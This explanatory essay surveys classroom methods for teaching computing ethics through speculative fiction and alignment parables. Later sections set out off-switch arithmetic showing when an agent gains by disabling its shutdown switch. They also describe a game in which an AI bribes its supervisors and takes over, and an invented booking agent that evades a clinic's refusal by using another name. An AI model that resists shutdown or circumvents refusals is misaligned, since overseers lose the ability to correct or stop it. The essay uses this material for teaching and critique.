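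Other instructors without much training in ethics found the discussion intimidating. Annuska Zolyomi, who used the exercise in a course on input and interaction at the University of Washington, wanted a primer on the ethical issues to help her prepare. The machine learning instructor wished he had spent more time debriefing, because many of his students' scenarios seemed close to existing technology. *Dynamite* (2025) presents an AI tool that may help by turning a live class discussion into slides for the debriefing. Some students had never seen *Black Mirror*, so the exercise's slides had to supply all the context. Klassen and Fiesler concede that a single session is unlikely to have a deep or permanent effect.

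### Dystopias and stereotypes

Students asked to write about technology going wrong will always find some way it could. Andrea Grover, who taught the exercise in an IT ethics course at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, wanted more attention to good outcomes. Fiesler encourages Light Mirror plots partly for this reason, but she admits they tend to be less compelling.

Defenders of dystopian stories reply that students hear plenty of optimism elsewhere. In *Black Mirror Pedagogy* (2021), Krutka, Caines and colleagues reported that asking students direct ethical questions about technology didn't always lead to deep thinking. They attributed this partly to the widespread belief that technology means progress, and wrote two dystopian activities to counter it. In the first, students supply a company, a slogan and some functions without seeing the story, and the teacher reads out the absurd result.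 In the second, students can see the story as they fill in the gaps.

But the second template calls whatever technology students choose "a weapon intended to hurt people", even if they choose a toaster, as the instructions suggest they could. Students are free to rewrite the text, but those who just fill in the gaps never have to decide whether the technology is harmful. The template also makes the main harm deliberate, which rules out stories like Ruth's, where nobody means any harm.

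An essay in Design Observer (2026) makes a better case for pessimism. It argues that new systems of surveillance and exclusion often repeat older ones, so people whose families have lived through something similar may be showing foresight when they seem negative. Stories about failure can also be hopeful. In the design fiction workshops described in *Hopeful Failure* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026), participants repeatedly imagined technology breaking down, and their characters responded by rediscovering abilities that automation had hidden.

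Remedies may be harder to think of than harms. *Speculative frictions*, a study of young people's speculative writing about AI, found a wide range of worries but limited ways of imagining political responses to them. A teacher who is pressed for time should therefore shorten the first half of the Writers Room, not the second.

Morgan Ames, who used the exercise at Berkeley, warned that people rely heavily on their own experience when they speculate, and so repeat their stereotypes. In an earlier job as a user experience designer, she had seen colleagues try to imagine a typical user and almost always come up with a middle-class white person. The plots in the 2022 study fit this pattern. Instructors recalled stories about class inequality and some about gender, but none of the specific examples they described involved race. Most said they had few students of colour.

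Johnson-Matthews addresses this before the writing starts. She points out in her slides that the protagonists of many *Black Mirror* episodes are white and middle or upper class. She then shows news stories about people technology has failed, including a Black man whose passport photo was rejected because of a facial recognition fault.

Other researchers have changed who invents the scenarios. Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026), in *Putting the "Black" in Black Mirror*, ran the exercise with Black women and femmes, who used their pitches both to criticise existing systems and to imagine liberating alternatives. *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026) describes a weekend storytelling programme for Black girls that draws on Afrofuturism, a way of imagining the future from a Black and Afrocentric perspective. Such projects can't change who is in a particular computing class, but a teacher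 could use the resulting stories as examples. Relying on one or two minority students to correct everyone else would be unfair, and Ames noted that such students sometimes keep quiet to avoid standing out.

The exercise can ask students to imagine harms that some of their classmates already live with. Neil Ernst, at the University of Victoria in Canada, worried about asking a class to imagine secret police using facial recognition when police in some students' home countries already use it. Klassen and Fiesler advise instructors to adapt the exercise to their students. Letting groups choose their own topics helps, although students still hear the other groups' pitches.

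Two instructors also expected the television reference to become dated, but it has lasted fairly well so far. *Meta-Romance and Recasting Desire in Hotel Reverie* (Soni, 2025) discusses an episode that Netflix released in April 2025, and Bell's *Syllabus* describes a first-year seminar at Rice University built around the series. *Using Science Fiction to Discuss Ethics in Software and Information Systems* (de Meireles and Silva) reports that software engineering students in Brazil, aged 19 to 21, included *Black Mirror* when asked what science fiction they knew, but rarely mentioned works from 1966 to 1982. If students stop watching it, a teacher can use another story about near-future technology, as Fiesler already does.

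### Versions with language models

Teachers and researchers have adapted the idea since 2022. *Critiquing Computing Artifacts through Programming Satirical Python Scripts* (2023) draws on it for an assignment in which students write satirical programs. In *Generative AI and Ethical Speculation*, Fiesler invites people to pitch *Black Mirror*-style stories about tools such as ChatGPT. Other researchers have used language models to write the stories or help write them.

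*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on Klassen and Fiesler's work and adds a comparison group. The researchers had language models write five-sentence stories about the benefits and harms of health products. They asked 45 participants to describe the possible benefits and harms of an AI system. One group started straight away, another read the stories first, and a third discussed them with simulated experts.

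The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types. In the group without stories, 79% of answers fell into three of them: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy. The researchers measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, which is zero if every answer is of the same type and about 4.1 if answers are spread evenly over all 17. Entropy was 2.3 without stories, 2.9 with stories, and 3.7 with stories and discussion. Only the discussion group mentioned political harms or violence aided by technology. The range of benefits also widened, which suggests that pairing hopeful stories with dark ones can broaden discussion of both benefits and harms.

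This is better evidence than the instructors' impressions, but it doesn't show that students learn to speculate. Participants read stories but didn't write any, and they may have repeated harms that the stories or simulated experts had just mentioned. A wider range of harms also isn't necessarily more accurate. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Zhao and colleagues measured only short-term effects.

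*Ethics of Justice and Ethics of Care* (Kiani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when students write with a model's help. Grover, one of the instructors in the 2022 study, co-authored the paper and taught the course. The analysis covers 19 students who each wrote three stories of about 1,000 words. They wrote the first, about facial recognition, without AI; the second, about humanoid robots, with free use of ChatGPT; and the third, about AI and jobs, after guided practice in using ChatGPT for creative writing.

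When students could use ChatGPT freely, many submitted nearly identical plots, often about sentient machines with rights. Some had pasted the assignment into ChatGPT. With guidance, the plots became more varied, and some students wrote their own outlines or drafts and asked ChatGPT for feedback. Students spent less time on the two assignments that allowed AI but were about as satisfied with their stories. Because the topic changed each time and students were also gaining practice, Kiani and colleagues can't say how much of the difference was due to guidance. A robot topic, for example, may invite stories about sentience. Still, the similarity of the plots suggests a risk for the Writers Room, where groups are supposed to learn from each other's ideas. Teachers could have students choose a harm and a victim before they use a chatbot.

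Language models can also join the discussion. *Ethics Training Agents* used them in a role-playing exercise with 45 undergraduates and reported a positive influence on ethical sensitivity.

### From a single victim to a catastrophe

Starting from Cambridge Analytica, at least one of Fiesler's classes has imagined a catastrophe in which a "benevolent" AI manipulates everyone on Earth with personalised content to keep the peace, then realises that the planet is overpopulated. The plot raises a real alignment problem, since the AI pursues a worthy goal by means that few people would accept. But the story jumps from a political consultancy to control of the whole world, and the standard questions don't require students to explain how the AI gained so much power or why nobody stopped it.

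Ruth's story goes only one step beyond existing products, so students can compare most of it with things they know. A global catastrophe usually takes many steps. Students can't reach one in a single step, and if they skip to the end, they lose the exercise's main check on plausibility. The exercise also doesn't require them to estimate how likely their story is.

Having one main character causes a similar difficulty. It works well for biased hiring, surveillance, manipulation or dependence on a machine, because a particular person suffers and a product team could have made a different choice. It works less well if the danger comes from companies or countries racing to deploy systems they can't control, because an ordinary victim would see only the result. A group could write about an engineer or a government official instead, but changing one product would not be enough to prevent the disaster.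 That would probably take an agreement between rivals.

Teachers can adapt the exercise by repeating the first step. After finishing Ruth's story, the group could ask what changes when the same assistant runs ten million homes, and then what changes when it can rewrite its own software. At each stage, students would have to explain what made the step possible and who could have refused to take it. They could also try threat modelling, a systematic search for ways a system could be attacked or misused. Mozilla Foundation's *Black Mirror Writers Room* offers this as an alternative to writing an episode. The extended exercise would take more than one class and produce something closer to a speculative scenario than to a blurb for a television episode.

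## Design fiction, science fiction prototyping and ethics games

Students in the Writers Room pitch a television episode. They could instead make a design fiction, an object from inside the episode such as the home assistant's manual, a complaint to its maker or the minutes of the meeting where the company approved it. Teachers also ask students to outline stories about real technologies, or to play games in which they speak for the people a product affects. These exercises are closer to engineering than the Writers Room is, because they are meant to produce ideas for a better design.

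### Objects from the future

Bruce Sterling, a science fiction writer, coined the term "design fiction" in his 2005 book *Shaping Things*. He had already contributed to a panel on science fiction at the main conference for interface researchers in 1992, which Jordan and Silva cite as an early case for the value of fictional futures in the field. Julian Bleecker, a designer and engineer, developed the idea in a 2009 essay. A post on The Society Pages about a workshop on the everyday ethics of driverless cars quotes his description of design fictions as "part story, part material". Sterling later defined design fiction as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". A diegetic prototype is an invention that works inside the fictional world.

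Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby developed a similar approach in product design. From the late 1990s they practised what they called critical design, making objects meant to get people to question technology rather than buy it. One was a table with compasses set into its top. The needles twitched when someone put a laptop on it, a reminder of the electromagnetic fields in an ordinary home. In their 2013 book *Speculative Everything*, they argued for using design to discuss what kind of future people want.

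Speculative design, critical design and design fiction overlap, but Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish them by emphasis in *Let's Talk Futures*. Speculative designers ask "what if" questions, even about improbable futures. Critical designers aim for controversy and reject the assumption that technology must always offer a solution. Design fiction relies most on narrative and places an invented technology in a detailed social setting. Blythe and Encinas (2018) compare it to the thought experiments of physics and philosophy in *Research Fiction and Thought Experiments in Design*. In their view, fiction sometimes predicts the future correctly, but it is mainly valuable for helping people think carefully about a technology.

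A story with a plot draws attention to different things than a made-up document does. *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education* (Kohno and Johnson, 2011) suggests that students consider a wireless glucose monitor for children with diabetes. Parents can check the readings over the internet and call the child or the school nurse. But a parent might be controlling, a bug might raise a false alarm, or the child might want to sneak a cookie. In a story, a boy at a birthday party reaches for the cake and his phone rings. To write it, students have to work out what the boy wants, what he will do to get it and who suffers for it, so they notice motives and consequences.

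A design fiction about the same monitor could be the school's policy on glucose alerts. It has no hero or plot, but one clause forbids pupils to wear a friend's monitor, and another settles which parent receives the alerts after a divorce. Readers have to infer what went wrong to prompt these clauses. They also notice who makes the rules and what everyone in this future considers normal. Sanchez and colleagues quote a published example, a fictional memo from an American university in which an ethics board reviews a study of social media and public health after the research is over. The memo was meant to show the limits of relying on such boards to decide what is ethical.

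### Stories that widen threat modelling

Science fiction prototyping began as a tool for engineers. Brian David Johnson, who worked at Intel, was one of its pioneers. In early 2010 he and Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, tried it in Kohno's optional final-year course on computer security.

Kohno and Johnson wanted stories to complement the threat modelling that the course already taught, for two reasons. People only model threats if they suspect that a product needs security, and the makers of a toy or a car may not. Threat modelling can also miss what a defence means to the people who have to live with it. For example, a wireless medical implant needs a password that doctors can find in an emergency. Tattooing the password on the patient would ensure that the patient always has it, but the tattoo may remind patients of the concentration camps.

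Johnson and Kohno's assignment sheet, *Science Fiction Prototyping, the Broader Content, and Computer Security*, has each small group pick an emerging technology that raises security questions "without easy answers" and then plan a story set in the near future. The group considers what would happen if everyone adopted the technology, what the worst and best outcomes would be, and how it would work in an average home. The characters must also have problems unrelated to the technology, because people in the future will still have boring jobs and put off taking out the rubbish.

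Students write an outline rather than a full story because Kohno and Johnson believe that most of the learning happens in the planning. The outline has three acts. The first introduces the people and the technology, which then affects them in a way they didn't expect. The second explores the consequences until a solution becomes clear, and the third considers what follows from that solution. Finally, students write two or three pages on how their understanding of the security issue changed and how they would design the technology differently. They had two weeks between choosing a topic and handing in the work.

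The sheet's worked example is Johnson's own story "Nebulous Mechanisms", based on a research paper about making domestic robots slightly irrational so that they cope better with complicated surroundings. In the story, robots at an asteroid mine have started going to church on Sundays. An investigator finds that they don't pray or do anything else there. The habit is irrational, but it helps them cope with the dangerous mine, and now they can't work without it. The tiny robots in one employee's pacemaker also stop working on Sundays, so she has to drink herself unconscious to survive.

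Johnson and Kohno draw fairly general questions from the story, such as whether engineers can put bounds on irrationality and build in safety mechanisms, which someone could have asked without it. The pacemaker suggests a more specific lesson, that behaviour which is harmless in a mining robot can kill when the same software runs a medical device. A teacher marking the reflections could look for this kind of detail, which students are unlikely to reach without working through a plot.

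Kohno and Johnson wrote up their approach, experiences and recommendations for other courses. Their account is useful to a teacher who wants to copy the assignment, but it can't establish that the stories made students better at finding threats. The reflection isn't a neutral test either, because it asks students how the process expanded their understanding, which assumes that it did. It would be fairer to have students list the threats they can see before they start the outline and again when they finish, so that the teacher can count the threats that the story added.

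Kohno helped originate the method, and his department still uses the assignment, but only occasionally. In *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules*, Roesner and Kohno give priority to two other assignments in the undergraduate course.

### Fictions with an author's statement

Baumer, Berrill and colleagues (2018) take a more literary approach in *What Would You Do?*. They present five short design fictions in several genres, each paired with a statement by its author. They compare how the pieces bring out ethical issues and consider how design fiction could advance discussion of ethics in computing.

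This format is easy to set as coursework, and the statement makes it more useful. Classmates can read the fiction, write down the ethical problem they see in it, and then read the statement to see what the author intended. If the two differ, the piece may be unclear or may raise a problem its author missed. The statement also gives the teacher something to mark besides the prose. The collection shows what people can write in this form, but it doesn't measure what they or their readers learned.

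### Judgment Call

Judgment Call is a tabletop game that Stephanie Ballard, Karen Chappell and Kristen Kennedy published in 2019 for product teams in industry. It combines design fiction with value sensitive design, a method in which designers identify the people a technology will affect and try to build values such as privacy and autonomy into it from the start. Players write reviews of a product as if they were people who had used it or been affected by it.

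According to *Ethics Training Agents*, the game has four stages of 10 to 15 minutes each. Players first list the stakeholders, including people the product affects indirectly and people it excludes. Each player then draws a random role, which combines a stakeholder, an ethical value and a positive, neutral or negative stance, and writes a review of the product as that stakeholder. To do this, the player imagines features the product might have, then an experience the stakeholder might have with them, and then what the stakeholder would say. In the third stage, the group looks for problems that recur across the reviews, and in the fourth it proposes solutions.

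The random draw is the cleverest part of the game because an engineer who loves the product may have to write a scathing review as someone who can't use it. The reviews are still guesses, however, and a player who has never met a blind person may rely mostly on stereotypes when writing as a blind customer. The game also covers only one product at a time, whereas players in a role-play about an AI race act for whole companies and governments.

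Here is how a class might use the format for an AI agent. The invented product, Errand, makes phone calls and bookings on its customers' behalf. One student draws a clinic receptionist, the value of fairness and a negative stance, and writes:

> Two stars. Errand is great if you're the one who has it, but I've never bought it. I run the front desk at a physiotherapy clinic. Errand's customers want the earliest appointment, so it books three and cancels two the night before. On Monday we had eleven empty slots while people who had phoned us were still on the waiting list. I wrote and told it to stop booking here. It thanked me for my feedback, then booked again an hour later in the name of the customer's husband.

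The class might start with a requirement nobody could test, such as that Errand should respect other people's time. A better one would be that when a business refuses a booking, Errand stops, tells the customer, and doesn't approach the business again under another name. Engineers can check this by having a simulated clinic refuse the agent a few hundred times and seeing what the agent does next. The triple bookings need a separate rule, perhaps one appointment per complaint.

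The receptionist can't explain why Errand switched names, so another student could write the company's incident report. Suppose the report shows that the software logged her refusal under the same code as a busy line, which means that the booking failed and the software should try another way. The class can then add a requirement that Errand record refusals separately from technical faults. Writing both the review and the report is worthwhile because students can identify the harm in the first and a mechanism behind it in the second.

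The requirements would also make Errand's customers wait longer for appointments, and a rival agent that still booked three at a time would look better. Students should discuss whether the company would keep its rule under that pressure, or whether clinics or regulators would have to impose one on every agent.

### Playing with AI agents

Running Judgment Call for a whole class takes many facilitators. *Ethics Training Agents*, published in September 2026, reports an attempt to replace them with AI. The researchers, most of them at KAIST in South Korea, recruited and paid 45 science and engineering undergraduates, none of them first-years. The students worked in 15 groups of three strangers. Each group held a typed discussion with three AI participants on a web page, while another AI agent kept time, called on people to speak and summarised. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, released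 in 2024.

Each AI participant had a character and a moral outlook. A social welfare student represented care ethics and worried about people being left out, a philosophy student represented deontology, and an engineering student represented pragmatism. The groups discussed Memora, a contact lens that records what the wearer sees. The researchers adapted it from a *Black Mirror* episode. The discussion took about an hour and followed the four stages of the original game, except that groups finished with several solutions instead of choosing the best one.

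Before and after the discussion, students rated themselves on eight statements. Four measured awareness of ethical issues, for example that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups, and four measured reasoning about consequences. Both scores rose substantially, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 1.43 for awareness and 1.28 for reasoning. Researchers usually consider 0.8 large. In interviews, students gave the most credit to listing stakeholders and writing reviews. One said that, as an engineering student, they usually went straight to the problem and the solution.

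These gains are less impressive than they look. Students rated the statement that design choices affect different stakeholders in different ways before and after an hour that began with listing stakeholders, so they may have learned what the researchers hoped to hear. The researchers didn't ask students to find the problems in a new product or check whether the effect lasted, and they had no control group. They explain that a fair one is hard to design because removing the agents also halves the group size, but a few groups playing the original game with pen and paper would have given some idea of what the AI contributed.

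The students' ratings of one another and of the agents are more revealing. On a four-point scale, they rated their human peers higher on every measure:

| Average rating | Human peers | Care ethics agent | Deontological agent | Pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the discussion | 3.31 | 2.99 | 3.03 | 2.91 |
| Diversity of ideas | 3.06 | 2.28 | 2.34 | 2.39 |
| Influence on the rater | 3.18 | 2.78 | 2.74 | 2.71 |

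The agents did help in some ways. They stuck to the topic when students wandered off it, and they suggested concrete stakeholders, such as a pedestrian walking past someone wearing the lens. One student began to wonder whether the care ethics agent would be satisfied with a proposed solution. The agents also asked questions that students thought too obvious to ask. When a student named Memora's data manager as a stakeholder without much thought, an agent asked what he meant, and he realised that the manager could misuse people's recordings.

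Students wanted opponents who would argue back and explain their reasoning, but the agents agreed with almost everything and offered a stream of acceptable ideas. The design was partly responsible. After students in the pilot complained about long messages, the researchers capped the agents' messages at 150 characters, which left little room for an argument. Newer models with different instructions might do better. Students were also harder on the agents' mistakes than on people's. When the social welfare agent proposed putting an LED in the contact lens, one student lost trust in it, but said that the same idea from a human social welfare student would have been understandable.

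The most worrying result is that the agents drew students away from each other. Students put 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to agents. About 60% would be expected by chance, since three of the five others each student could question were agents. Students said that questioning a person might seem confrontational. Yet in the science fiction course at Illinois Chicago, students credited their classmates with noticing what they had missed. A teacher using this system could keep the AI facilitator and have each student question a classmate before turning to an agent.

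### Does the design change?

Students can enjoy any of these methods without proposing changes to the product, but the Memora discussions produced ideas that a design team could accept or reject. One student proposed that the lens show the footage behind each AI summary so that wearers could check it. Another wanted the lens to switch off in sensitive places, and compared this to South Korea's restrictions on drones. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the solutions, so it is unclear whether the game produced better ones than an ordinary meeting would have.

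Good discussion can also fail to reach the people who build the system. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of model cards, which are documents that report how a machine learning model performs. Participants who filled in the cards thought about the ethics of their decisions but recorded only the decisions they considered ethical. In class, a teacher can guard against this by collecting the requirements as well as the fiction. Each requirement should cite the line in the story or review that prompted it and include a test that the current design would fail.

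It is hard to say how often researchers evaluate this kind of work. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers, published between 2015 and January 2025, that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. Ten aimed mainly to provoke ethical reflection, including the study of the Black Mirror exercise, and another ten aimed mainly to anticipate threats. The reviewers recorded who wrote the scenarios and who evaluated them, but by evaluation they meant judging or commenting on the scenarios themselves. They don't report how many papers tested whether the exercise taught anyone anything or improved a design. People other than the papers' authors took some part in 56 of the 59, but their participation isn't evidence that the exercises had an effect. In 17 papers, participants helped create the scenarios without having an equal say, and in 12 of those the creators also evaluated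 the scenarios.

The larger review by Sanchez and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, because it covers how papers imagine the future, not whether doing so works. They screened 2,621 of the most cited papers on human-computer interaction from 2008 to 2023. Only 205 discussed the future in any depth, while 259 mentioned it in passing. They found that researchers rarely examine how plausible their distant futures are, and often leave out the steps that would lead there. Students make the same mistake when they jump from Cambridge Analytica to an AI that rules the world.

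Part of the difficulty is that, as Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum point out in *Evaluating Design Fiction*, it isn't clear what makes design fiction good or bad. A gallery piece may succeed by starting an argument. Teachers have an easier task because they can say what they want students to learn. If they want students to find more threats, they can have one group write reviews of a product and another work through an ordinary checklist for the same product, then ask someone who doesn't know which group was which to judge the results. Until more teachers make such comparisons, the main arguments for these exercises are that they are cheap and that a few of them force students to take a point of view they would not have chosen.

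### Speculation as a sales pitch

Students who invent a product may also become too fond of it, and they have plenty of examples to follow. Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum note that design fiction now appears in chief executives' speeches. Sanchez and colleagues quote researchers who imagine their invention as "an empowering personal device that anyone would carry and use every day". This description reads like an advertisement and leaves out anyone who might not want the device.

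Some courses combine design fiction with business. Schaar and Baeza (2022), in *Using Design Fiction to Teach Ethis In Design*, adapt methods for teaching entrepreneurship and bring together science fiction, speculative design and social enterprise so that students can criticise design ideas on ethical grounds. This could bring ethics into a business plan early, when the plan is easy to change. But a student who needs the venture to succeed also has a reason to portray it favourably. It would be safer to have someone else write the harmful scenario, or to assign the negative role at random, as Judgment Call does.

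The discussion of solutions at the end of the exercise can also turn back into a product pitch. In the first rounds of one Memora group's discussion, the AI participants suggested voice feedback, encryption, a better summarising algorithm and a way for users to edit the summaries, all of which add something to the product. A student proposed removing live video streaming because criminals could abuse it. Two of the AI participants asked what the alternative would be, and the student then offered a replacement feature that would share written summaries. The questions were reasonable, since some users might rely on streaming. But Dunne and Raby's tradition exists partly to resist the idea that every problem needs another feature, and a class should be free to conclude that a company shouldn't build the product at all.

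## Asimov's robots, King Midas and the paperclip maximiser as lessons in alignment

A teacher of alignment can start from a story in which the reason for the failure is already clear, whereas students who invent a faulty product must also invent the reason it fails. Three well-known stories are short enough to tell in a few minutes, and in each, someone gets what they asked for but not what they meant. Asimov's robot has rules that conflict, King Midas makes a careless wish, and the paperclip maximiser pursues one goal to the exclusion of everything else.

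### Speedy runs in circles

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun. They send a robot called Speedy to a pool of it 17 miles away. Five hours later he hasn't returned. They find him circling the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

Asimov's robots obey Three Laws. A robot may not harm people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people's orders, unless this would break the First Law. It must protect itself, unless this would break either of the other two. In the story "Runaround", Donovan orders a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury. Each Law acts in Speedy's brain as a force with a certain strength, rather than as a step in a strict ranking. The manufacturer strengthened the Third Law because Speedy is as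 expensive as a battleship, and Donovan weakened the Second by giving his order casually. Volcanic gas near the pool can corrode a robot, and the danger grows as Speedy approaches. At a certain distance the two forces are equal, so he circles the pool.

A class can reproduce this with invented numbers. Suppose the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a strength of 20, and the danger pushes him back with a strength of 100 divided by his distance in miles. He stops 5 miles from the pool. Doubling the danger moves him back to 10 miles, but he is still stuck. The engineers discover this when they throw down a chemical that produces more of the gas. Speedy retreats, then drifts back as the gas disperses. Powell then walks out into the deadly sunlight, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law outweighs the other two.

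Sensible objectives can combine to produce behaviour nobody wanted. It is reasonable to protect an expensive robot and to give a casual request less weight, but the manufacturer and Donovan each set the strength of one objective without considering the other. Donovan also left out the most important fact, which was that the men would die without selenium. If Speedy had known this, the First Law should have sent him to the pool at once. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes a real-life equivalent, in which the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid a moving object such as a plastic bag.

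Students may conclude that the Laws basically work and only need tuning, especially as the First Law saves everyone in the end. But *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that much of *I, Robot*, the collection that includes the story, is about what goes wrong when someone changes the strength or order of the Laws. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives an example from Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, where a criminal can divide a crime among several robots so that none of them recognises its part. The same work considers replacing the Laws with a numerical value for every possible outcome. This would avoid arguments over what "harm" means, but somebody would still have to choose the numbers, as with those that already govern Speedy's behaviour.

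### Midas gets his wish

King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. His food, drink and family turn to gold, and in the version that AI and Faith retells from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, he starves to death. In the Roman poet Ovid's version, a god lets Midas wash the gift away in a river.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the Midas myth to criticise what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and a machine finds the best way to achieve it. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that people can't specify everything they care about, so a highly capable machine with an incomplete objective could be catastrophic. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he quotes a similar warning from 1960 by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The 80,000 Hours podcast pairs Midas with a more ordinary example, YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which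 was meant to maximise viewing time and reportedly nudged people towards extreme political views because that kept them on the site.

Wording wishes more carefully, the obvious moral of these stories, helps but isn't a reliable solution. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems completed the task as defined but not as intended, reports that experienced developers expect most objectives to have loopholes. It advises them not to trust a new objective even after extensive testing.

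A system can have the knowledge to work out what people mean and still do something else, if its training rewarded something else. It is therefore also wrong to conclude from these stories that the machine fails because it is too stupid to understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Conn (2016) imagines a household robot that finds no meat in the fridge and cooks the cat, because it doesn't know that the cat has sentimental value. Today's language models can explain why nobody wants this.

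Russell's solution is to make the machine unsure of the objective and have it treat a request as evidence of what the person wants. He told Conn that a good robot would have asked Midas, "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, puts this idea into mathematics. The robot in the paper can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give a person the chance to stop it.

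Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that granting Midas's wish is worth +10 to him and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If Midas always judges correctly, he will allow the good outcome and prevent the bad one, so asking him is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 6 more than acting at once. Even if he chose wrongly 40% of the time, asking would be worth 1.8, which is still more than acting at once. But a robot that is certain the wish is worth 10 gains nothing by asking and loses whenever Midas stops it by mistake, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

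Uncertainty is a limited remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

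Russell himself lists harder problems. A machine that assumes people always act rationally might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that they wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and a machine could influence them to make them easier to satisfy, for example by teaching Midas to prefer a golden daughter. Even a machine that serves people well could leave them helpless, a risk for which Russell cites "The Machine Stops", the Forster story from the Kentucky course.

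### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser, the most famous parable in AI risk, takes up only a few lines of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wanted to show that an AI far more intelligent than people need not have human motives. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, he imagines well-meaning programmers creating such an AI by mistake. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

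The parable combines two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so a brilliant machine won't necessarily realise that paperclips are pointless. The second idea is that very different final goals lead to similar instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. The maximiser threatens people without hating them, because they are in its way and are made of matter it could use.

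Bostrom and Russell disagree about whether to give AI a fixed goal. Bostrom argued that an agent with a definite top goal won't choose to replace it, because doing so would make the current goal less likely to be achieved. A friendly AI would therefore stay friendly, which he saw as a good reason to build AI with an explicit top goal. Russell considers fixed objectives a mistake. Their disagreement depends largely on whether developers can get the goal right the first time, because an AI with a bad goal wouldn't choose to replace it either.

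### The arithmetic of staying switched on

Suppose an agent will make 1,000,000 paperclips if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off before it makes any. It could disable the switch, but would then make 1,000 fewer clips. If it does nothing, it can expect to make 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 clips. If it disables the switch, it will make 999,000, which is 99,000 more, so it has a reason to disable the switch even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same reasoning applies to any risk of shutdown above 0.1%.

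This result depends on several assumptions. The agent cares only about the number of clips and values twice as many twice as much. It knows about the switch and can plan around it. Shutdown means no clips, and disabling the switch always works and sacrifices only the 1,000 clips. The agent also treats shutdown as bad luck, not as a sign that people don't want the clips. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

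| Change to the example | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 900,000 clips | 999,000 clips | Disable |
| The goal is only to make at least 500,000 clips | 90% chance of success | Certain success | Disable |
| A replacement machine would make the clips after a shutdown | 1,000,000 clips | 999,000 clips | Leave alone |
| People might notice, which raises the chance of shutdown to 25% | 900,000 clips | 749,250 clips | Leave alone |
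| The agent values what people value, and they would switch it off only if the clips were harmful (+1 for a useful clip, −1 for a harmful one) | Value of 900,000 | Value of 799,200 | Leave alone |

A modest goal doesn't remove the incentive, because a 90% chance of reaching it is still worse than certainty. A replacement machine removes the incentive only if the agent doesn't care which machine makes the clips, and monitoring works only if the agent can't evade it. An agent would leave the switch alone if it also valued obeying its operators at more than 99,000 clips.

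The calculation shows what a certain kind of agent would prefer. It does not predict a disaster, because it does not show whether anyone will build such an agent or whether the agent could defeat the people trying to stop it. Bostrom's paper concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could help with other dangers.

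A nicer goal can still lead to harm, although students may also think it would solve the problem. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an AI that tries to increase the number of smiles, as a measure of happiness, by rearranging everyone's face.

### Playing the maximiser

Frank Lantz, a game designer at New York University, released the browser game *Universal Paperclips* in October 2017, and some 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days. The player is the AI and starts with a single button that makes one paperclip. Players sell clips to buy wire and machines, and earn Trust from their human supervisors, which they exchange for more computing capacity. Later they bribe the supervisors, take over the planet, turn everything on it into clips, and send self-copying probes into space.

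Students who play the game pursue instrumental goals before anyone explains the term. According to an essay in Vice, solving climate change and bringing about world peace matter to the player only because they earn Trust. Lantz says in the same essay that a game like this shows players "what it means to be fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". The ending makes the difference between means and ends especially clear, because once the rest of the universe has run out, players who want the last few clips have to dismantle the factories and drones they spent hours building.

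The maximiser also has its own alignment problem. The player has to give the probes some independence, and a few of them abandon the goal of making paperclips and become enemies.

The game can mislead students about how easily an AI could take over, because Lantz designed it so that players could win. In Bailiwick Express' *A browser game about AI making paperclips*, Lantz said that many people misunderstand Bostrom, whose point is that a disaster is possible, not that it is likely. Players also feel compelled to continue, which a real system need not. A teacher with time for only one class could let students play for half an hour, then have them list each sub-goal they adopted and what it would have meant for the people in the game.

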